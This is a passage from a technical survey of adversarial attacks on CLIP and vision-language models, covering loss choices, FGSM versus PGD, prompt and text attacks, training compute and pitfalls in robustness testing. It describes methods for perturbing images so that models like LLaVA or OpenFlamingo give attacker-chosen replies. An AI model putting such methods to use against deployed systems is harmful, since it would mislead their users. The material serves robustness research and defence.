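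Research on ordinary classifiers describes the effect of very low and high temperatures. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows that at very low temperatures the attack direction becomes a "label flip" between the true class and the class that the model ranks first, or the nearest wrong class if the model still gets the image right. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies targeted attacks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In that setting, the cross-entropy gradient at a high temperature is roughly a scaled-down version of the gradient of a simpler loss that uses only the target's score, so an attack that keeps only signs moves in a similar direction with either loss. This result assumes that the classes' weight vectors roughly cancel out, which may not hold for CLIP prompts that share one template.

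The temperature used in training has a separate effect because it changes the model itself. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that classifiers trained at high temperatures have small gradients that point towards all the wrong classes at once. The lack of a single clear direction might hinder FGSM, though the small gradient size would not.

The choice of temperature T is easy to overlook when reproducing an attack on CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) gives its loss over class prompts without a temperature, which amounts to T = 1. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes one. The two formulas, implemented literally, could produce different perturbations from the same image and prompts.

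### Choosing a loss

Cross-entropy over class prompts is the natural choice for attacking zero-shot classification, but attackers also use other losses.

| Loss | What the attack does | What the attacker needs besides the image encoder | Works from the unchanged image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over class prompts | Moves the image from the correct prompt towards wrong ones | All class prompts and a label | Yes |
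| Similarity to the correct prompt | Moves the image away from one text | That text | Yes |
| Contrastive loss over captions | Moves the image from its own caption towards others in the batch | A batch of captions | Yes |
| Embedding distance | Moves the embedding away from its original position | Nothing | No |
| Next-token loss | Makes a reference answer less likely | The whole text-generating model, a prompt and an answer | Yes |

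The contrastive loss treats the other captions in the batch as wrong answers, so the same image can get a different perturbation in a different batch. Waseda and colleagues use only the half of CLIP's loss that matches images to texts. The other half compares each caption with every image in the batch, so adding it would make the perturbation depend on the other images as well.

Embedding distance uses no text at all. The attacker tries to maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖², the squared distance between the perturbed and original embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved an inequality that links this distance to classification. They stated it for the embeddings that two versions of CLIP give the same image, but the proof works for any two image embeddings a and b and any text embedding t:

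$$|\cos(a, t) - \cos(b, t)| \le \frac{2\,\|a - b\|}{\max(\|a\|, \|b\|)}$$

In the dog-and-cat example from the first section, the perturbation lowered the dog similarity by 0.025, so by the inequality the embedding must have moved by at least 1.25% of its length. The embedding must therefore move for CLIP's answer to change, but not every movement changes the answer. Doubling the embedding's length, for example, leaves every cosine the same. That movement can still matter to chat models such as LLaVA, which use the embedding without scaling it to length 1, but losses based on cosine similarity never push the embedding in that direction.

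For a model that generates text, the usual loss adds up how unlikely the model finds each word of a reference answer, given the image, the prompt and the words before it:

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p\left(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1},\, \text{image},\, \text{prompt}\right)$$

Backpropagation then runs through the language model, the projection and the image encoder to the pixels. This works even when the encoder is frozen, because freezing prevents weight updates but still lets gradients reach the image.

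A photograph has many correct captions, so an attack that makes one of them unlikely may only lead the model to another. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore ran a separate attack against each of the five human captions for a COCO photograph, then continued from the attack that had done the most damage. For questions, they targeted the five most common of ten human answers and also tried to force the replies "Maybe" and "Word". They compared this procedure with an earlier single-attack one by running both on 200 COCO photographs at 4/255. Both were used against OpenFlamingo, a text-generating model built on CLIP's image encoder, here fitted with a hardened encoder. The new procedure lowered the caption score to 21.7, compared with 55.6 for the old one. The new procedure also ran its first attacks at a lower numerical precision and added a final one at a higher precision, so the extra captions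 may not explain the whole gap.

### Why embedding distance needs a random start

Plain FGSM does nothing with the embedding-distance loss. Let J be the matrix that records how each entry of the embedding responds to each pixel value. The gradient of the loss at a perturbation δ is

$$\nabla_\delta \, \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 = 2\, J(x+\delta)^\top \left( f(x+\delta) - f(x) \right)$$

At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero. The distance is zero for the unchanged image and cannot be negative, so this is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient. With the convention sign(0) = 0, FGSM therefore returns the original image.

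A random start avoids the zero slope at δ = 0. Suppose an image has one pixel value and its embedding changes by three times as much as the pixel does. The loss is the squared change in the embedding, 9δ², and its slope is 18δ. At δ = 0 the slope is zero, so the step doesn't change the pixel. From a start of 0.5ε the slope is positive and the step raises δ to the upper limit, ε, while from −0.5ε the step lowers it to −ε, where the loss is the same.

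For a whole image and a small random start δ₀, the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJδ₀. Multiplying by JᵀJ strengthens the parts of the noise that the embedding is most sensitive to and weakens the rest. Repeating this multiplication is the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* uses the same idea to analyse iterative attacks. PGD repeats the multiplication many times, while FGSM does it only once, so the quality of FGSM's perturbation depends more on the random starting noise.

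That noise already has some effect on CLIP. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which proposes a defence applied when the model is in use, argues from a first-order expansion that small random noise moves the embedding of an unaltered image more than that of an attacked image. A random start should therefore give a stronger signal on an unaltered image than on an attacked one.

Other measures of change also have zero gradient at the original input. The cosine distance between the original and perturbed embeddings is smallest when nothing has changed. So is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how two probability distributions differ, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the loss in an earlier attack called Co-Attack. Cross-entropy against the model's own top answer avoids the problem because it treats that answer as 100% certain, while the probability the model assigns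 to it is normally lower. An attacker without the true label can therefore still use plain FGSM.

The gradient is also nonzero if the two embeddings come from different encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues' training method, FARE, compares the perturbed image's embedding from the encoder being trained with the original image's embedding from an untouched copy. The two encoders start out identical, so the gradient at the unchanged image is zero. By the end of training at 4/255, the mean squared distance between their embeddings of unchanged ImageNet images was 47.6. FGSM would then have a nonzero gradient to use, but its step would mostly increase the difference that training had already produced, which need not be the change to which the encoder is most vulnerable.

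### How the text shapes the perturbation

Waseda and colleagues measured how much the choice of loss matters on CLIP. They attacked each of 10,000 random ImageNet images with several losses, then computed the cosine similarity between the perturbed image and the original image, the prompt for its label, and a detailed caption written by InternVL-2.5-8B. The attacks used PGD, which takes multiple steps, so the results show the direction in which each loss pushes the image rather than how far a single step moves it.

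| Loss used in the attack | Original image | Label prompt | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Label prompts | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Captions | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Embedding distance | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Distance and label prompts | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| Distance and captions | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

Each text-based attack most reduced the image's similarity to the kind of text that guided it. Attacks guided by label prompts cut label similarity by 58% and caption similarity by 35%, and attacks guided by captions roughly reversed those figures. A 35% drop is too large for Waseda and colleagues' description of the label-guided images as minimally changed relative to the captions. But they are right that these images stay closer to a description of the scene than caption-guided images do.

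They then tested whether this matters for training. Their method, QT-AFT, trains CLIP's image encoder on examples made with the combined distance and caption loss. After training on ImageNet, the model averaged 25.8% accuracy on 16 other datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255. Replacing the captions with labels gave 23.3%, and training with embedding distance alone gave 22.4%. Removing the nouns from the captions lowered the average to 23.2% but raised accuracy on a dataset of textures from 14.6% to 20.8%, probably because its labels are adjectives.

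The advantage was less clear on a larger CLIP model. QT-AFT averaged 24.7% over 12 datasets, compared with 25.5% for the version trained with embedding distance alone. Without one medical imaging dataset, QT-AFT would be slightly ahead.

An attack can also depend on the exact wording used for a class. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked pictures of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to a single template such as "A photo of a {label}". The attack lowered this similarity for every image. Similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", fell for only 64.8% of the same images. When the researchers matched such descriptions with separate patches of the picture, the similarity fell for 28.6%. For some of the remaining images, it rose.

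These percentages measure how often similarity to the correct class fell, which differs from how often CLIP was wrong. CLIP can misclassify an image even when its similarity to the correct text rises, if its similarity to a wrong text rises more. The patch-based comparison also changes how the model processes the image, so the 28.6% does not measure the effect of wording alone. Still, a perturbation that makes CLIP fail with one prompt may be much less effective when a user words the prompt differently.

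Zhang and colleagues respond by attacking several descriptions of each class at once. They generate the descriptions with a language model, keep the five closest to the class name and minimise the image's average similarity to them. This adds little to the gradient calculation. When all embeddings have length 1, the average similarity equals the inner product of the image embedding and the average of the five text embeddings, so one backward pass is enough.

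Their training method, SAFT, uses these examples with two PGD steps at 1/255. Under 100-step PGD at the same budget, it averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 datasets unseen in training, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method they tested. Under AutoAttack the lead was smaller, at 30.1% against 28.9%. On three datasets, SAFT beat the earlier method by 6.4 points with the training template and led with all 12 unseen templates, by up to 7.0 points for phrases such as "a tattoo of the {label}".

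### Prompts in models that generate text

Text-generating models depend even more on wording, because users can ask anything about a picture. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied whether one perturbed image could force the same reply to many prompts. They attacked three such models at 16/255, usually aiming for the reply "unknown", and counted a success only if the reply matched the target exactly.

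On OpenFlamingo, a perturbation made with one prompt succeeded on other prompts 22% of the time. It did better on questions about the particular image (39%) than on requests for a caption (5%). Making the perturbation with ten prompts raised the overall rate to 62%. More attack steps could not make up for using only one prompt, since the single-prompt attack barely improved after 300 steps.

FGSM can attack several prompts at once by adding up their losses. If g₁ to g_n are the gradients for n prompts, the step is ε·sign(g₁ + … + g_n). Gradients partly cancel at pixel values where their signs differ. If the losses are linear, the step increases their sum by ε‖g₁ + … + g_n‖₁, which is never more than the total increase from attacking each prompt with its own perturbation. A shared perturbation therefore tends to be weaker against each prompt than one made for that prompt alone.

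Using more than ten prompts also brought little improvement. Luo and colleagues had more success with a method called CroPA, which alters the prompts during the attack. It changes the image to make "unknown" more likely while changing the numbers that represent the prompt to make that output less likely, so the image is adjusted against increasingly difficult prompts. This raised the success rate to 74%. CroPA's success also depended on the target text, with a rate of 87% for "metaphor" but 55% for "not sure". The perturbations were specific to their images, and they almost never worked on new images with new prompts.

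All these attacks took many steps, and a single step is unlikely to force an exact reply. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce chosen sentences with a perturbation limit of 2/255. Their attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000. FGSM is better suited to untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer.

### Attacking the words

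A pixel value can change from 120 to 121 and still be valid, but there are no valid steps between one letter or word and another. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) represent a sentence as a table with one row per character and one column for each character in the alphabet. Each row has a 1 in the column for its character and zeros elsewhere. An FGSM step of 0.02 might leave a row with 0.98 in the "d" column and 0.02 in several others, which does not correspond to any character.

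Language models convert words into lists of continuous numbers. A gradient step can change these numbers, but the result is hard to turn back into text. CroPA takes sign steps on these numbers. When Luo and colleagues replaced each altered list with the nearest real word, they got the original prompt back every time.

Attacks on text therefore search through possible edits, and they count changed characters or words where an image attack would use ε. The attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use in training first tries a space at each of 50 random positions in a sentence and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The search takes 100 trials to change one character and does not need the gradient with respect to the text.

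Small edits can also change a sentence's meaning, while changing a pixel by 1/255 almost never changes what a picture shows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which 56.5% of word-level attacks altered the meaning, and during training they reject edits that create a new English word. Training CLIP's text encoder this way raised its accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker changed one character.

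Zhou and colleagues attacked CLIP's images with 100-step PGD at 1/255 and its text prompts with BERT-Attack. In BERT-Attack, a language model suggests replacement words and the attacker keeps the one that moves the text embedding furthest. The attack could replace one word or word fragment per prompt, usually in the class name. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
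|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.6 | 9.3 | 79.7 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62.3 | 4.6 | 37.2 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 59.5 | 1.9 | 19.7 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |

The image attack was much stronger than the text attack on every dataset. The text attack caused a drop of 9 points with 10 classes and 46 points with 1,000, perhaps because a longer list contains more names that are easy to confuse. The text attack also assumes that the attacker can rewrite the class prompts, which the owner of a classifier would normally control. Attacker control of the text is more realistic in retrieval, where strangers may write the captions.

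Attacking both the images and the text was slightly less effective than attacking the images alone on three of the four datasets. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues computed the image perturbation against the original prompts, so it no longer matched the prompts exactly once their words changed.

Their training method, MMCoA, matches perturbed images with the original texts and original images with perturbed texts. When training and testing both used ImageNet, MMCoA raised accuracy under the joint attack from 1.8% to 30.0%. TeCoA, an earlier method that trains only on perturbed images, reached 12.0%. Under the text attack alone, TeCoA scored 15.8%, barely above the 13.7% of CLIP without adversarial training, while MMCoA scored 41.3%. When the models trained on ImageNet were tested on other datasets, TeCoA's average accuracy under the text attack was no better than CLIP's.

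## What one gradient step costs

Almost all the computation in neural network training goes into forward-backward passes. Each pass runs a batch of images forward through the network to compute the loss, then works backward from the loss to compute the gradients. Ordinary training takes one pass per batch to update the weights. Each attack step adds another to compute the gradient with respect to the image. FGSM training therefore takes two passes per batch, and PGD-K training takes K + 1.

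| Training method | Passes per batch | Computing saved by switching to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | – |
| FGSM, with or without a random start | 2 | – |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 33% |
| PGD-3 | 4 | 50% |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 75% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 82% |

PGD-10 training takes 5.5 times as much compute as FGSM training. The ratio is below ten because both also have to update the weights. Compared with PGD-2, which several methods for fine-tuning CLIP use, FGSM saves only a third of the compute. Attacking a finished model involves no weight updates, so PGD-10 then takes ten times as much compute as FGSM.

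These counts are based on every pass taking the same time. An attack step doesn't need the gradient with respect to the weights, so careful code can skip computing it. As a rule of thumb, the forward computation, the gradients that lead back to the image and the weight gradients each take about the same time. By this estimate, FGSM training takes 5 units of time per batch and PGD-10 training takes 23, a ratio of 4.6.

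More attack steps take more time but hardly any more memory, because each step can discard its intermediate results before the next one starts. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained small classifiers with many methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, training with FGSM took 1,996 seconds and training with PGD took 7,027, and both used at most 1.39 GB of memory.

Pass counts can also understate training time. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) counts three forward and two backward passes for gradient alignment, a term that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed adding to the loss to stabilise single-step training. That is only one more forward pass than plain FGSM, but the count leaves out the work of differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. In Pan and Yao's tests, gradient alignment took 2.8 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 and longer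 than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

### "Free" adversarial training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" training, which avoids the extra pass. A backward pass that computes the weight gradients has already done nearly all the work needed to compute the pixel gradients, so "free" training gets both from the same pass. It uses the weight gradients to update the weights and the pixel gradients to move the perturbation by a full FGSM step, then clips the perturbation to the budget.

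A single step per batch would leave the perturbation a step behind, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row. To keep the total computation the same, it divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. With m = 8, 80 nominal epochs are 10 passes through the data.

The saving has drawbacks. Each weight update uses a perturbation computed against slightly older weights. The method also carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, so a new batch starts with a perturbation made for different images. Finally, the model is updated m times in a row on the same images, which may be less useful than updates on m different batches.

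### The timings from 2020

Wong and colleagues reported the best-known timings for FGSM training, using image classifiers. They trained a robust CIFAR-10 model in 6 minutes on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and a robust ImageNet model in 12 hours on four. Free training had taken 10 and 50 hours, respectively, to reach similar robustness.

Most of the CIFAR-10 speed-up came from two techniques that Wong and colleagues borrowed from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, rather than from FGSM. One was a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily and then falls, so that training needs far fewer epochs. The other was mixed-precision arithmetic, which does many calculations with 16-bit numbers. They applied both techniques to the older methods too, and measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy at 8/255.

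| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original version | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free (m = 8), original version | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free (m = 8), fast techniques | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, fast techniques | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

Training with the final FGSM version was about 780 times faster than with the original PGD-7. PGD-7 with the fast techniques was already 284 times faster than the original. Cutting the number of epochs accounted for a factor of about 20, and faster epochs accounted for the remaining factor of 14, partly because the original used a different network. Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM then made training another 2.8 times faster. The final version was also about 106 times faster than free training, and FGSM again accounted for a factor of 2.8.

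The time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. Free training makes one pass per nominal epoch, FGSM two and PGD-7 eight, and their times with the fast techniques are in the ratio 1 to 1.9 to 8.0. FGSM was about four times faster than PGD-7 per epoch but only 2.8 times faster overall, because it needed 15 epochs instead of 10. The comparison also depends on the 45% target, since PGD-7 reached about 51% when it ran for 69 minutes, higher than any FGSM version tested.

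On ImageNet, free training took 52.2 hours at ordinary precision and 38.8 hours at mixed precision, while FGSM took 12.1 hours at mixed precision. At that precision, each pass through the dataset took roughly 25 minutes with both methods. FGSM was faster because it needed 30 passes (15 epochs of two passes each) instead of 92. Free training performed worse when Wong and colleagues gave it the full set of fast techniques on ImageNet, so FGSM's advantage was that it worked with a short schedule.

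### Fine-tuning CLIP

Most methods for adversarially fine-tuning CLIP freeze the text encoder and train only the image encoder, so the class-prompt embeddings don't change and can be reused throughout training. Zhang and colleagues use five descriptions for each class, but still compute the embeddings only once, before training starts. Comparing an image with 1,000 stored embeddings of 512 numbers each takes about half a million multiplications, compared with billions in the image encoder.

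Extra work on the image side takes much more computing. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues decided against a method that crops each picture into several patches.

Captions are harder to store than class prompts. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes training on images from the web with their original captions, so each batch brings new text. The text encoder has to process each batch's captions, but only once, since every attack step can reuse the embeddings. This adds a fixed amount of computation per batch, which slightly reduces the share that FGSM can save.

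Many methods also add terms to the training loss, and these can require more compute than the attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) compares four methods on CLIP ViT-B/32, all using PGD-2, batches of 128 images and an RTX 3090 card. TeCoA trains on the perturbed images with an ordinary classification loss. PMG-AFT and the paper's own method, CAW, also compare the model being trained with the original CLIP, and TGA-ZSR compares maps of the image regions that each model attends to.

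The last two columns are estimates based on the assumptions that TeCoA's three passes take equal time and that the attack takes the same time in all four methods.

| Method | Memory (GB) | Seconds per batch | Attack's share of the time | Time FGSM would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 12.9 | 0.65 | 67% | 33% |
| CAW | 16.0 | 1.08 | 40% | 20% |
| PMG-AFT | 18.4 | 1.06 | 41% | 20% |
| TGA-ZSR | 21.2 | 1.13 | 38% | 19% |

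For the three more elaborate methods, the attack accounts for less than half of the training time, and switching to FGSM would cut the total by only about a fifth. With PGD-10, the attack would again take up most of the training time. For TGA-ZSR, it would take up about three quarters, and switching to FGSM would cut the total by about two thirds.

FGSM would do little to reduce memory use, which is often the first limit on training. A backward pass requires storing the activations, or intermediate results, of every layer for every image in the batch. TGA-ZSR needs 21.2 GB at a batch size of 128, close to the 24 GB on an RTX 3090. A larger batch would need a card with more memory or a way to split the work, however few steps the attack takes. The limit on batch size matters most for contrastive losses, because a smaller batch gives the model fewer wrong captions to learn from.

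Training fewer weights does not save much time either. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports times for non-adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. Nearly all the methods that ran backward passes through the encoder took 17 to 21 minutes, whether they trained all the weights or only a few. Methods that worked on stored image embeddings took 2 to 9 minutes, but adversarial training can't use stored embeddings because the attack keeps changing the images.

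*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports similar results for adversarial training, although it tested a classifier of the same general type as CLIP's image encoder rather than CLIP itself. LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, reduced peak memory by only 6%, from 6.55 to 6.13 GiB, because activations take up most of the memory. It also made each training step 46% slower.

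The number of epochs can matter as much as the number of attack steps. TeCoA originally trained for ten epochs with PGD-2, which takes 30 passes per image. Waseda and colleagues follow a later recipe of two epochs with PGD-10, which takes 22. The later recipe uses a stronger attack and gives better results, though it also changes the optimiser. Ten epochs with FGSM would take 20 passes, only two fewer than two epochs with PGD-10.

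Failed runs and tuning also add to the compute used. Two FGSM runs use more compute than one PGD-2 run of the same length, so repeating an FGSM run even once eliminates the saving. Teymourian and colleagues similarly criticize single-step methods for classifiers, many of which need separate tuning for each dataset.

### Training through a language model

Each attack step takes more computation when the loss is on generated text, because each pass also has to run through the language model, even if that model is frozen. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 has a language model with 7 billion weights and an image encoder with about 0.3 billion. The language model also processes about as many image patches as the encoder does, plus the words. A pass through the whole model should therefore take more than 20 times as much computation as a pass through the encoder alone.

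*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small image-text model, using an H100 card with 80 GB of memory. An attack through the encoder alone finished in about 100 seconds and used much less memory than an attack through the whole model, which could run for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. Both were multi-step attacks and they had different aims, so the difference between them doesn't measure the time or memory a single step needs.

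How much compute FGSM saves in training depends on which parts of the model the attack uses. If both the attack and the weight update go through the language model, the earlier counts apply, and FGSM uses 82% less compute than PGD-10. If the attack uses only the encoder but the update uses the whole model, the update takes most of the compute. If an encoder pass takes 1 unit of compute and a full pass takes 24, PGD-10 training would take 34 units per batch and FGSM training 25, or about a quarter less.

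Using a smaller language model also reduces the computation. During training, *AdPO* (2025) attacks a complete chat model with PGD-10, but the language model in it has only 450 million weights. The training changes only the image encoder, which can then replace the one in a larger model such as LLaVA-1.5.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, give timings for training on a much larger scale. They trained a CLIP model on adversarial images from the start instead of fine-tuning an existing one, which took about a week on a v4-512 pod of Google's TPU chips. To limit the cost, they began with small images and a weak attack:

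| Stage | Image size | Attack | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | PGD-2 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | PGD-3 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | PGD-4 | 128 million |

If the computing needed for a pass is proportional to the number of pixels, this schedule takes about 3.5 times as much computing as the same training without attacks. FGSM would have cut the total by about 43%, from a week to roughly four days. That saving is proportionally modest compared with the saving against PGD-10, but it would still have freed a very large machine for about three days.

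Wang and colleagues then trained a version of LLaVA with attacks that ran through the language model. Training with PGD-5 and LoRA took about a day and a half on four machines with eight A5000 cards each. FGSM needs two passes instead of six, so it could have shortened the run to about half a day.

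## FGSM as a test of robustness

Testing a trained model with FGSM takes little compute, but the test checks only one perturbation per image. A model that withstands that perturbation may still fail on another within the same size limit.

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the model gets right under every allowed perturbation. For n images, it is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the model is right about } x_i + \delta\right]$$

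where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. FGSM replaces the minimum over all perturbations with the result for a single one, which can only be the same or higher. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper bound on R(ε). The errors it finds are real, so a low score proves that a model is fragile, while a high score proves very little.

Combining attacks, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose FGSM fools a model on 40 of 100 images and PGD fools it on 60. If PGD succeeds on every image where FGSM does, robust accuracy is at most 40%. If FGSM succeeds on ten images where PGD fails, robust accuracy is at most 30%, which is lower than the bound from either attack alone. AutoAttack combines its four attacks this way.

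### How far off FGSM can be

The clearest comparison of FGSM with a multi-step attack at equal budgets comes from image classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The model classified 50.8% of the images correctly after one FGSM step, but only 0.4% after ten steps of 1.6/255 each. A tester who used only FGSM would conclude that the model withstood attack on half the images, when it had almost no robustness at that budget.

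The gap between FGSM and PGD is smaller at small budgets and on adversarially trained models. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) compared FGSM with PGD-7 on Swin, an image classifier that uses a transformer, as many CLIP encoders do. At 4/255 and 8/255, the two attacks produced similar perturbations. As the budget grew, the perturbations became less alike and FGSM raised the loss by less relative to PGD. But these models started from robust weights, and adversarial training tends to make the loss more linear, so plain CLIP may well show a larger gap.

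PGD with few steps can also greatly overstate robustness. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned Swin to recognise dog breeds, training only its final layer, with FGSM examples at 4/255. The model's best accuracy under PGD-10 was 69.0%, but AutoAttack cut it to 54.3%. They ran AutoAttack on a random sample of 1,000 images, and the standard error of about 1.6 points is too small for chance to explain a gap of almost 15 points. Since a ten-step attack can miss this much, a one-step attack like FGSM is a poor basis for any claim of robustness.

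### Unequal budgets on CLIP

Tests of AdvCLIP-LoRA show how unequal budgets complicate a comparison of attacks on CLIP itself. This 2025 method makes CLIP more robust when only a few labelled images per class are available. It trains LoRA's small added matrices against a perturbation that it carries over between iterations and updates with the gradient itself rather than its sign. FGSM therefore matters mainly in the tests, where its budget was 10 and PGD-20's was 2.

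The model without adversarial training, fine-tuned on 16 images per class, scored 73.4% on ImageNet. FGSM lowered its accuracy to 14.6%, while PGD lowered it to 5.5% with a fifth of FGSM's perturbation budget. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so robust accuracy R(ε) cannot rise as the budget ε grows. Robust accuracy at FGSM's budget was therefore at most 5.5%, and FGSM's estimate was at least 9.1 points too high.

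That conclusion is possible only because PGD did more damage with a smaller budget than FGSM's. If FGSM had produced the lower score, its larger budget might have been the whole reason. The figures also don't show how much damage FGSM would do at PGD's budget. A shorter step usually does less damage, but it can do more when the loss is curved, as in the tests of Inception v3.

The same problem affects the scores of defended models. If a defence gains 20 points under FGSM and 10 under PGD, it may resist single steps better than repeated ones, or the different budgets may explain the gap. Ranking the two attacks would require running both at the same budget, ideally at several budgets.

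### A small gap on hateful memes

A 2025 workshop study, *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, found almost no difference between FGSM and PGD on CLIP when the task was to detect hateful memes (pictures with captions). The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged memes that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful memes that the model flags).

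| Input under attack | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Image and text | 62.60 | 61.12 |

On images, PGD lowered F1 by only 1.66 points more than FGSM did. But PGD looks surprisingly weak here, so the small gap doesn't show that a single step comes close to the worst case. With two possible answers, an attack that turned nearly every correct answer into a wrong one would leave almost no hateful memes correctly flagged, and F1 would approach zero.

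Multi-step attacks have done much more damage to CLIP in other tests. When Naghavian and Tavassolipour attacked it with 100-step PGD, its accuracy fell below 1% on nine of 15 datasets. The weaker result on memes could be due to too small a perturbation budget, too few steps, or a loss that did not match the final decision.

The F1 score also makes the damage harder to interpret. If half the memes were hateful, a model that ignored its input and flagged every meme would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7, which is higher than CLIP scored under any of these attacks. F1 scores in the low 60s may mean that the attacks made CLIP's predictions unreliable without consistently making them wrong.

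*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* concludes that CLIP is more vulnerable to attacks on images than to attacks on text, but its F1 scores don't support this. Text attacks lowered the scores as much as image attacks did, or slightly more. The study also reports that image attacks moved the embeddings further, which is better evidence for its conclusion, although a larger movement doesn't necessarily cause more errors.

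The retraining results are also mixed. The study describes recovery as complete only when both encoders are retrained, but retraining both brought F1 to just 69.9 under FGSM and 71.4 under PGD. When only the image encoder was retrained and both inputs were attacked, F1 was 62.1 under FGSM but 71.8 under PGD.

### Gradient masking

Sometimes a model resists an attack only because its gradients are misleading, which is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, but the gradients vanish or point away from them, so weak attacks miss them. Designers can cause gradient masking by accident, and failed single-step adversarial training can also produce it.

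A one-pixel example shows how it happens. Suppose a change of δ, between −1 and 1, alters the loss by

$$\delta - 0.3\sin(10\delta)$$

The loss generally rises with δ, but the sine adds a small ripple. At δ = 0, the trend has a slope of 1 and the ripple has a slope of −3, for a total of −2. FGSM therefore moves to δ = −1, which lowers the loss by 1.16, when moving to δ = 1 would have raised it by 1.16. The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.3, but it makes FGSM move in the wrong direction.

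Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose such failures. One is to take more steps. PGD with a step size of 0.1, starting from zero, moves to −0.1, then to −0.2, and keeps alternating between those two points. The loss at −0.1 is 0.15 above its original value. PGD therefore does better than FGSM, which shows that the single step failed, but it gets stuck on a ripple far below the maximum of 1.16, and more steps from the same start would not help.

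Random restarts can get around this. PGD with small steps reaches δ = 1 if it starts above about 0.75, and a uniform random start has a one-in-eight chance of doing so. Ten restarts raise that chance to 74%. A tester should keep the most damaging result for each image, because averaging over restarts would count the failed attempts as evidence of robustness.

Another check is to raise the perturbation limit. In the example, FGSM raises the loss by 0.15 when the limit is 0.1 but lowers it by 1.16 when the limit is 1. A larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation, so an attack that becomes less effective as the limit rises must be failing to find stronger perturbations that the limit allows.

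A very large budget, such as 128/255, gives an especially clear test of an attack because it allows every picture to be turned into the same mid-grey rectangle. The model must then give the same answer for every image, so its accuracy can be at most 0.1% if there are 1,000 equally common classes. If measured accuracy stays well above that, the attack has failed. A single FGSM step may fail this test even on an undefended model, so the test is more informative with a multi-step attack.

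Attacks that use no gradients avoid misleading slopes. In the one-pixel example, trying both ends of the range finds the maximum. An image has too many combinations of pixel values to try them all, so Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, changes randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that help the attack. If it fools the model on images where a gradient-based attack with full access to the model failed, the gradients were probably misleading.

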